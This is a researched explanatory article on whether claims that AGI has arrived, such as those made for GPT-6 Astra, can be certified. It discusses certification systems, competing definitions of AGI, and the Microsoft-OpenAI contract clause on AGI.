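# AGI claims without an independent certifier, and company statements as evidence for them

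## What it means to claim AGI and to certify the claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, though its exact meaning is disputed. In September 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Nvidia said it had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Within days, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Nobody had the authority to rule on either statement. The US government's review of new models before release is voluntary and explicitly does not amount to advance approval, and Europe has no pre-release check (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra,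 and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). O'Brien asked in 2024 who decides when a company has attained AGI (*Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence*), and an article in The Next Web said that no governing body exists that could officially declare a model capable of it.

An AGI claim is a statement that a named system, or AI in general, has reached AGI. In many industries, claims that buyers and the public rely on go through certification, in which an independent body formally states that something meets a published standard.

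### The parts of a certification system

Electrical safety marks are a familiar case. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires certain electrical products in workplaces to meet safety standards, but it leaves the testing to private laboratories that it recognises. Each laboratory has its own registered mark and a list of standards it may test against. According to OSHA, once a laboratory has certified a product, it authorises the manufacturer to apply the mark. A buyer who sees the mark on a power tool does not have to trust the manufacturer about the tool's safety or know anything about insulation.

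Certification starts with a standard. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the international definition of a standard as a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. For safety marks, the federal rule *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* (eCFR) adds further conditions. The organisation that develops the standard must ordinarily take in the views of industry, experts, users, consumers and government, and must keep the standard in step with national codes. A standard can meet all these conditions and still be inadequate for its purpose. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element is not enough to give confidence in the pot's electrical safety.

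Under the same rule, a testing laboratory needs proper equipment, trained staff, written procedures and a calibration programme, and it must be "completely independent" of the manufacturers and vendors whose goods it tests. After a product passes, the laboratory must also inspect production runs at the factory and check in the field that people are using its mark properly.

OSHA in turn vouches for the laboratory. The agency reviews the application, visits the site if necessary, publishes a preliminary finding and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. Recognition lasts five years, and the laboratory must then renew it. The chain of vouching has to end somewhere, and Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditors attest to their own compliance with the international standard for accreditors. Some accreditors also submit to assessment by their peers.

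A certificate is worth little if nobody can revoke it. In 2008 OSHA revoked its recognition of Applied Research Laboratories after finding deficiencies in the laboratory's testing and certification. The rules had given the laboratory the chance to correct the deficiencies or request a hearing, according to ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (2/26)* (2008). Owners of certification marks also police their use. In June 2026 the safety-testing company UL Solutions (2026) warned the public about fire extinguishers that carried its mark although it had never evaluated them.

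Both levels have routes of appeal. The eCFR text requires laboratories to handle complaints and disputes "under a fair and reasonable system". If OSHA's staff propose to reject a laboratory's application, the laboratory may revise it or send the original to the Assistant Secretary of Labor with its reasons. The Assistant Secretary's decision is final within the department.

### First, second and third parties

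The general vocabulary for certification comes from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Conformity assessment is the demonstration that a product, person, organisation, claim or other object fulfils specified requirements. Because the object can be a claim, the term can apply to claims of AGI.

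ISO/IEC classifies assessments by who carries them out. A first-party assessment comes from the person or organisation that provides the object being assessed. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a purchaser. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. Investors in a product, and its advertisers and promoters, count as first parties, as does an outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control. Regulators who enforce consumer-protection law count as second parties because they represent users.

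ISO/IEC also distinguish independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). AI companies buy so much from one another that they are often independent without being impartial. A developer builds the AI system in question, while a vendor sells AI or what AI runs on, including chips. OpenAI, Astra's developer, does not control Nvidia, a vendor. But OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, as Revell noted, so Huang could hardly be impartial about how the public received the model.

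An attestation is a statement, issued after a review and a decision, that something has fulfilled the requirements. ISO/IEC calls it a declaration when the first party makes it. A third party's attestation is a certification, or an accreditation if it concerns the competence of a testing or certifying body. A manufacturer may therefore test its own product and declare that it conforms, but cannot certify it, according to the online guide StandardsPortal. In disputes over AGI, "declaration" has a different meaning, which is a formal AGI claim intended to trigger a contractual, legal or corporate consequence.

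Declaring one's own conformity is a respectable practice. Carnahan and Phelps say that it generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with a bad product. The supplier names the requirements and keeps documents that support the declaration, such as test reports. The two September statements did not meet even this standard. As the AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal, observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

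### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, distinguishes between evaluation, verification and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably, along with "certification". Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation behind it. Verification is the narrower task of checking whether a specific claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The paper calls for audits by third parties with deep access to non-public information, and proposes a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, to indicate how much confidence each audit can give. Certification is the formal statement that may follow from any of these activities.

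Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 90 out of 100 test problems. Running the model on the problems is evaluation. Marking the answers again to check the score is verification. An auditor would examine the company's records, and might discover how many attempts the company made before the one it published, or whether the problems were already in the training data. Even after all three, the model is certified only if an independent body compares the result with a published standard and states that the model meets it. Carnahan and Phelps make the same point about testing in general, that a test yields information and attestation is a separate step.

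ISO/IEC also distinguish verification, which applies to claims about past events or results already obtained, from validation, which applies to claims about an intended future use. The claim that AGI has arrived falls under verification, while a promise that a model will be able to do an accountant's job next year falls under validation. In both cases the assessor looks for objective evidence that the object fulfils specified requirements, so an assessor cannot confirm a claim that comes without them. An audit likewise needs its requirements defined before the work begins.

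### Benchmarks, harnesses and operational definitions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to measure and compare AI systems. A score shows how well a system did on those tasks, but it doesn't show whether they cover enough of what people mean by general intelligence, which is the same problem as the coffee-pot problem.

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It sets the model's tools, its memory and how it manages context, the text the model can draw on at a given moment. The choice of harness can greatly affect results. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another.

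An operational definition specifies a test and a pass mark, so that a system can fail it. Carnahan and Phelps describe a standard of this kind for water pipes. It specifies the pressure a pipe must withstand and how to test a sample, but lets the manufacturer choose the material. "Roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks" doesn't specify which tasks, which humans or what score, and rival definitions of AGI specify these differently or not at all.

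### Two senses of "primary evidence"

A company's statement is the primary and best source for what the company said. Its exact wording matters because headlines tend to make claims sound more definite. Fried reported from the briefing that Brockman spoke of a personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

As evidence that Astra is AGI, those same words are testimony from an interested party. A reader can be certain that Brockman said them and be no closer to knowing whether they are true. Press coverage makes the two easy to confuse, because a statement that appears in a dozen outlets starts to look well supported. If all twelve are quoting one briefing, the repetition adds no independent evidence.

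A company's statements about its own model are first-party evidence, meaning evidence from the claimant. They have some value because they may draw on substantial insider access, as Brundage and colleagues point out. The people who know most about a model's failures, training data and unpublished test runs work for the company selling it, but that conflict of interest makes the company's statements less credible. Third-party evidence comes from assessors independent of the claimant and its customers. These assessors may have no conflict of interest, but they often lack the access to see what matters.

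### Which parts are missing for AGI

Certifying a claim of AGI first requires a standard, and all the later steps depend on it. There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, as the AGI Society put it, and no recognised body has approved one by consensus.

Some testers are independent. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, itself ran the benchmark on Astra. But the benchmark measures how well a system copes with unfamiliar interactive environments, and ARC Prize cautions that even a saturated score, one so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates the top systems, is not proof of AGI. Testing is therefore the most developed part of the certification chain, but it does not establish whether a system is AGI. Nobody accredits testers to judge AGI claims either. Even for safety and security claims, where auditors could at least work from company policies and applicable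 regulations, Brundage and colleagues say credible oversight of auditors is still to come.

Without a certificate, there is nothing to suspend or withdraw. A company that puts UL's registered mark on an untested fire extinguisher can expect a public warning, but no certifier controls the use of the word "AGI". The power to withdraw a certificate would matter more for AI systems than for fire extinguishers, because AI systems keep changing after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust the model or the software around it and users change how they behave. There is also no route of appeal. Critics can publish objections to a claim and developers can publish replies, but there is no forum in which either is owed an answer.

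The lack of legislation does not fully explain why AGI claims have no independent certifier. According to ISO/IEC, an accreditation body can get its authority from government, contracts or market acceptance. Carnahan and Phelps list trade associations, consumer organisations and purchasing agencies among the bodies that may own a certification scheme, and one of their examples, the Energy Star label for efficient appliances, belongs to a voluntary programme. A consortium of universities or insurers could in principle announce an AGI certificate now, though its authority would depend on how far buyers, rivals and the press accepted it. The consortium would first have to decide what a system must do to pass, and the people who study AGI disagree about that.

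## Why competing definitions give different verdicts

The term AGI began as a name for a research programme, and nobody initially attached a test to it. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a little-noticed 1997 paper. In the early 2000s, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" to a group of AI researchers who needed a title for a book about machines with broad abilities, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the name as an attempt to return the field to its original goal after a run of narrow projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue.

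The list of tasks required for AGI then shrank. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of the field settled for what a person can do at a computer, and more recently for the "economically valuable" part of that. A consortium that wanted to certify AGI today would have to choose among definitions that measure different things. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts these definitions by what each counts as achieving AGI, and finds five kinds of measurement and one position opposed to measuring AGI at all.

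### What each definition counts

The most familiar definitions of AGI are based on task performance. Science Friday's *What Is AGI?* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describing AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This definition is appealing because it seems pedantic to ask for more than expert work across most cognitive tasks, but "pretty much any" leaves the list of tasks open, and a company that draws up its own list can leave out whatever its model does badly. "Humans" is just as vague, since the average adult, a specialist and the best person in the world would set very different standards.

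OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in terms of paid work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system must therefore do a wide range of jobs better than people, with little supervision. It doesn't need consciousness or humanlike thinking, as 吴 (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*. This definition ties AGI to a consequence that society cares about and can try to measure, but it mixes ability with price. An employer may replace a clerk with software that does the job worse but costs much less, and some human abilities have no labour market.

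OpenAI has defined AGI in more than one way. *Our vision for the future of AGI* calls it "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. A system that was smarter than humans but only gave advice could meet this definition but not the Charter's, which requires autonomy. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), restates the company's mission in terms of AGI but doesn't define it.

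*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris, replaces the single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis, depth, rates how well a system performs compared with people, in six steps: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. The other, breadth, separates narrow systems from general ones. Autonomy has a separate scale. A system counts as "emerging AGI" if it does about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better, across many kinds of mental work, including learning new skills. ChatGPT and Gemini qualified. But most earlier ideas of AGI fit the next level, "competent AGI", which no public system had reached, so a reader could cite the paper both for and against the claim that AGI has arrived.

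The grid is also incomplete because, as Scientific American noted, the paper doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human skill levels for comparison. Its verdict on existing models has also proved easy to misread. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the paper placed current systems at "competent" narrow AI and at no level of AGI, which contradicts both Scientific American and Aguilera Briones.

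Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed definition in *A Definition of AGI*, based on psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities with standardised tests. Under their definition, an AGI must match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of mental skills. They distinguish this from economic definitions, such as the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

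Their framework rests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up over a century by finding which test scores rise and fall together. It has ten domains worth ten points each, and a total of 100% signifies AGI. The tests are often simple for people. To check long-term memory storage, for example, an examiner might ask for the name of someone the system met yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues gave these scores:

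| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

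GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Its total score therefore depends heavily on weighting all ten domains equally, which Hendrycks and colleagues call one of many reasonable choices. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% while being unable to store any new memories, and they recommend publishing the score for every domain. In August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

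Critics doubt that such a list captures what matters. *A bad definition of AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a checklist misses something most people have and language models lack, because nobody has yet managed to define it. Aguilera Briones argues that a century of use has shown what these tests measure in people, but hasn't shown that the same questions measure the same abilities in a machine. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of these trade off against each other. She gave the example of young children, whose fast learning is linked to their poor planning.

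François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, gives no credit for knowledge. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it hasn't prepared for. His original test showed a system a few grids of coloured squares that followed an unstated rule, which it had to work out to produce the next grid. Most people find such puzzles easy, and memorised facts don't help. One objection is that a single kind of puzzle is a small sample of unfamiliar tasks. "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird," the computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News. Chollet's defenders reply that a system has a real gap if it fails at varied puzzles that ordinary people solve.

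The remaining position is to set no threshold. On this view, any list of the abilities that make a machine "intelligent" reflects a judgement about which abilities are worth having, so no single definition is available or even desirable. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the topic "highly contested" and want researchers to choose other goals. A commercial version of this position comes from Altman, whose company's stated purpose is to build AGI. 吴 reports that, shortly before Astra's release, Altman called AGI an extremely vague term and came close to dismissing it as irrelevant marketing.

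### Scoring the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, built a framework called DAF-AGI that evaluates definitions of AGI rather than AI systems. Its purpose is adjudication, so it tests whether independent, competent judges could use a definition to settle if a given system is AGI. Other purposes would favour other definitions. For instance, a regulator who wants early warning may accept false alarms that a judge could not.

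The next step is to collect definitions that are precise enough to show what they measure, that have a named source, and that appeared in a recognised publication or guide an influential organisation. Aguilera Briones groups them into families and picks one example of each to score as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Operationalizability: judges can turn the definition into a test, agree on the result, and fail a system that falls short.
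- Generality: the definition requires breadth across very different domains, fixed before anyone sees how the system performs, or else requires success in conditions the system hasn't prepared for.
- Autonomy: the definition states whether a system must act on its own. Either answer is acceptable, but silence scores low.
- Comparison: the definition says which people, or what other standard, the system must match.
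- Stability: the rule means the same thing over time, and any revision leaves a record and applies only to later results.

Aguilera Briones deliberately computes no total, since a single number would hide the disagreements that the exercise is meant to reveal.

| Family and example | Operational | General | Autonomy | Comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (composite) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
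| Economic substitution (OpenAI Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels (DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Skill learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Refusal | Low | – | – | – | – |

The written reasons are more informative than the grades. The Charter compares AI with human workers but doesn't specify which occupations, what quality of work or how much supervision. *Levels of AGI* describes what a good set of tests would look like but doesn't supply one. Chollet's programme loses marks for stability because its second benchmark was so much harder than the first that nobody can compare scores across the two, although the change was public and well justified.

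Aguilera Briones audits governance separately because an interested party can control even a precise definition. The audit records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones doesn't grade these institutional facts or treat an interest as proof of error. The Charter's definition was written by a company that can gain from either verdict, since saying AGI has arrived helps it raise money and saying it hasn't limits its regulatory and contractual exposure. Nobody is assigned to certify, there is no appeal, and the company alone controls revisions. The psychometric definition takes its ten domains from a theory that its authors don't control, but they chose the weights, adapted the tests and did the marking. The nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI publishes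 its rules and prizes, but its own staff design the tasks.

Aguilera Briones then tried the framework on a typical argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The argument passed under only one family of definitions, task performance, and only if judges accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. It failed on the psychometric definition because of the memory gap, and on Chollet's because the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. The verdict under *Levels of AGI* was "emerging". The economic verdict was indeterminate without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and the refusal family gave no verdict. The argument takes its comparison with a well-educated adult from the psychometric definition, which requires a match in every domain, but its scoring from the performance definition, which requires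 only many tasks.

That diagnosis is persuasive, and anyone can check it against the wording of the two definitions. The scores deserve less trust because Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria, did the scoring and composed the argument being tested, and nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same scores. The task-performance example is also a composite that Aguilera Briones wrote, so its four low marks partly reflect that wording. Aguilera Briones acknowledges these limits and discloses that governments taking up the paper's ideas would bring professional benefits to its author. The paper's evidence about AI systems comes from 2024 and 2025, and some of its verdicts are now out of date.

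### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

Whether GPT-6 Astra meets a definition of AGI based on task performance depends on details that the definitions leave out, such as who chooses the tasks and whom the model is compared with. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. If this list is the test and the average adult is the comparison, Astra passes easily, with 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems that most adults could not begin. According to the AGI Society, it also scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 considers closer to real office work. That score doesn't put Astra below human level until someone specifies which office workers to compare it with and how well they would do on the same test.

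To count as AGI under the Charter, Astra must be "highly autonomous", and whether it is depends on how reliable it has to be. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone on jobs of about 12 hours if succeeding half the time is enough, but only on jobs of about 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. "Most economically valuable work" is also unclear. A model without a body can't meet that standard if it includes nursing and construction, but might if it covers only desk work. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff, and a finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected. These statistics don't settle the question, because both are compatible with an AI that outperforms people at some work but not most of it. The Charter's condition is therefore unproven for Astra,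 although OpenAI's alternative wording, "generally smarter than humans", would be easier to defend.

Astra reaches the "emerging" level of DeepMind's grid, since much weaker models already had. Whether it is "competent" depends on a set of tasks that DeepMind didn't specify, so an assessor has to choose the tasks. The consultancy Forrester used its own criteria in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* and concluded that Astra is competent.

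Under the psychometric definition, the verdict depends on an unstated assumption about how much help a system may have. Nobody has published a score for Astra. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected an earlier model, GPT-5.4, to do better than GPT-5 if it ran inside an agent harness, particularly on memory, because the software can save notes and hand them back to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count such workarounds as memory and call them "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. Huxiu describes what looks like the same weakness in Astra, which invents its own notation to get through an unfamiliar environment and then discards it, so nothing accumulates from one task to the next. A zero for memory storage would keep Astra below 100%, but the result could be different if the harness counts as part of the system.

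Chollet's definition was one of those that AI clearly failed to meet in Aguilera Briones's exercise, but it is now among the most favourable to AGI claims. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest models generally act within the range of human efficiency once they understand how an environment works. But the verdict depends on what the efficiency measure counts. Astra is comparable to people if only its moves inside the test count, but including everything it processed in training makes it a very slow learner, because it trained on far more text than any person reads.

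Some people reject any threshold for AGI, so they give no score. Johnson, a critic quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because she says there is no stable definition to judge it by. Her reason counts equally against saying that Astra is not AGI.

### Already here in 2023, or still missing something

Some researchers think the argument over Astra comes several years late. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced that AGI had arrived. They cited the fact that language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He explains that generality and skill are independent, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but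 narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

Agüera y Arcas argues that language in particular should have this effect because a model trained on the narrow task of predicting the next word has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world to do it well. He therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that learning it makes the other tasks possible. Human brains complicate this idea, because people who lose their language after an injury can often still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. He answers that language models have no such division between linguistic ability and reasoning, and that users can ask them an open-ended range of things.

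Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness disagrees about the "general" in AGI. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. It would be more compact than a human mind and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason much better. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He says it lacks a creative spark.

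Much of this disagreement is about which systems to call AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig include systems that *Levels of AGI* calls "emerging", and they could accept every one of Astra's weaknesses without changing their minds. Bach asks for a mind that learns better than people from less, a requirement no human meets. If Goertzel's remark held for everyone in every occupation, it would describe a machine with human-level ability, which would support the claim under a task-performance definition. The creativity complaint is different, because a system might really lack creativity, but it is also the hardest to turn into a test. Agüera y Arcas suspects that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious.

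### Whether more evidence could settle it

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are essentially contested, meaning that competent speakers disagree about them endlessly even though none of them is confused. Calling a country a democracy both describes it and expresses approval, so two people may agree on all the facts about the country and still dispute whether it deserves the word. Aguilera Briones thinks that "intelligence" works in a similar way and therefore predicts that more evidence about what AI systems can do will not end the argument over AGI.

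The history of the dispute offers some support for this view. When Microsoft researchers wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, critics mostly accepted their account of what the model did and objected to the name. But Aguilera Briones doesn't claim that AGI fits Gallie's conditions completely. One condition is that the rival parties recognise a common example, and the obvious candidate is the human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues do take humans as the only existing case of general intelligence, but Gopnik denies that humans have it, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

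The prediction also needs narrowing. Evidence can quickly settle questions within a definition that has a test and a pass mark, as the change in the ARC results between 2025 and 2026 shows, but it can't establish which definition to use. That choice matters most while systems are uneven, with top marks in mathematics and none in memory. If one system could do nearly all paid work, match an educated adult in all ten domains and learn new skills from as little experience as a child, people who now disagree about Astra would have much less to disagree about, though Gopnik might still object to the word.

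Gallie's idea also weakens an argument against Astra. Huxiu reasons that the controversy would have stopped if AI had really crossed the threshold, so the controversy shows that AGI isn't here. On Gallie's account, people would keep arguing after AGI arrived just as they did before, so the controversy isn't evidence either way.

Other sciences have settled contested terms without full agreement. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a distant body more massive than Pluto, and had to decide whether it was a planet. The facts about Pluto weren't in dispute. In August 2006 members of the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet in the solar system must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition, so it became a dwarf planet. Some planetary scientists still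 reject the definition, but textbooks changed, and there is now an official count of the solar system's planets.

This is a good reply to the claim that AGI can never have a fixed meaning. A convention only has to be clear and come from a body whose decisions people follow. It doesn't have to capture what the word really means or be accepted by everybody. Lawmakers might have to adopt one anyway. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

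The comparison with Pluto is weaker on who would vote. Astronomers already had a union whose decisions on names they generally accepted, and no company's value depended on how Pluto was classified. A verdict on AGI can affect share prices, regulation and contractual rights, and the organisations with the most expertise often have the most to gain or lose. Aguilera Briones accepts that a convention may emerge, but doubts that it would be enough unless outsiders could challenge and revise it. On a smaller scale, two companies can write a definition into a contract, but it binds only them.

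## How a contract and a lawsuit tried to settle the question

Microsoft and OpenAI wrote a definition of AGI into a contract in 2019, and for nearly seven years Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on it. During that time the companies changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached, what test would apply and what would happen if it had. In April 2026 they removed the condition. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later fell out with its leaders, asked a California court in February 2024 to rule that one of the company's models was AGI.

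### A licence that stopped at AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) said that building a product would have changed its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licences would help pay for building AGI, and that OpenAI had no obligation to license any particular technology. Microsoft would profit from technology developed before AGI, but the deal excluded AGI itself.

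The 2019 announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field at the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. But according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a short item from The Verge, the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's Charter. A system that had mastered physics and music but needed constant supervision could fit the announcement's description but not the contract's definition. Outsiders could not compare the two until 2026, when the contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's case.

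In 2023 VentureBeat reported OpenAI's position that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI". Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover that system. In conformity assessment, a company's declaration about its own product is called a first-party declaration. By making this one, OpenAI could also cut off Microsoft, its largest investor, from the system.

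The contract gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. But OpenAI also had strong reasons to wait, because it depended on Microsoft for money and computers, and a declaration by its board would have ended the arrangement that paid for the research. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) alleges that as of November 2023 Microsoft had paid only a fraction of a promised $10 billion, and that OpenAI could not have operated without Microsoft's cloud.

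It was also unclear whether the board was free of Microsoft's influence. That same month it dismissed Altman, who returned within days on condition that several directors left. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's case, describes text messages in which Altman discussed candidates for the new board with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott. When Altman asked whether one person would be acceptable, Nadella answered "No", and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". The names are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how much the objections mattered, but Microsoft was commenting on who should sit on the board that would decide whether its licence had run out.

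### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 the news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the central passage. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit requirement as an addition to the older wording, so a system would have to both outperform people at most commercially valuable work and be able to earn that much.

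The maximum existed because OpenAI's for-profit arm, created in 2019, limited what investors could take out. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote at the time that the limit was larger than 90% of public companies, and she doubted that it was "terribly constraining", according to GeekWire's documents. Tying AGI to this limit protected Microsoft, which couldn't lose its rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors in full. OpenAI was making losses and expected its first annual profit in 2029, so that point was probably many years away.

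The condition makes sense as investor protection, and accountants can measure profits. But it is a poor test of intelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues' iPhone example showed. It is also less firm than it looks, because the "ability to generate" profits is a forecast. OpenAI could have argued that a new model would eventually earn $100 billion, and Microsoft could have disagreed.

The evidence for this version of the clause is second-hand, because neither company has published the 2023 agreement. The definition quoted from the 2019 contract has no profit condition, which fits The Information's account that the condition was added later. The reports don't suggest that the board lost its role as judge, and Musk's February 2024 complaint still describes the board that way.

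### The expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, and it needed Microsoft's consent. The 2019 deal had given Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including restructuring. According to GeekWire, these decisions required a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. Futurism reported that Microsoft would not agree unless a new contract guaranteed its access to OpenAI's technology even after AGI.

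According to Windows Central, OpenAI's executives discussed a threat of their own, which was to declare AGI by releasing a coding agent that surpassed an advanced human programmer. This would have been a weak case under the 2019 wording, because programming is one occupation and the contract required most economically valuable work. Microsoft could have sued for bad faith, but the litigation might have taken years. Nadella, whose company had the most to lose, had already made a fair criticism of self-certification in a podcast that February, when he said that a company awarding itself an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

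In October, OpenAI and Microsoft announced an agreement under which OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would now verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft accepted the restructuring and held about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

The panel looked like a large improvement because, for the first time, people outside OpenAI had to agree before a claim of AGI was accepted. But the panel would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, and the announcement gave nobody else a way to bring a case before it. It could therefore reject a premature claim but could do nothing if OpenAI delayed a declaration, which was the failure Musk had predicted.

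The companies published very little else about how the panel would work:

- **Members:** the announcement named nobody and didn't give the number of panellists or explain who would choose and pay them. "Independent" had no stated meaning either. An expert might be independent of OpenAI and still own Microsoft shares.
- **Criteria:** The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* found no clear definition of AGI and no standards for the panel to apply. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella had no shared definition or timeline, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*.
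- **Access:** the announcement didn't mention what the panel could inspect, such as unreleased models, training data or failed test runs.
- **Appeals:** it described no procedure for challenging a decision, no deadline and no duty to publish reasons.

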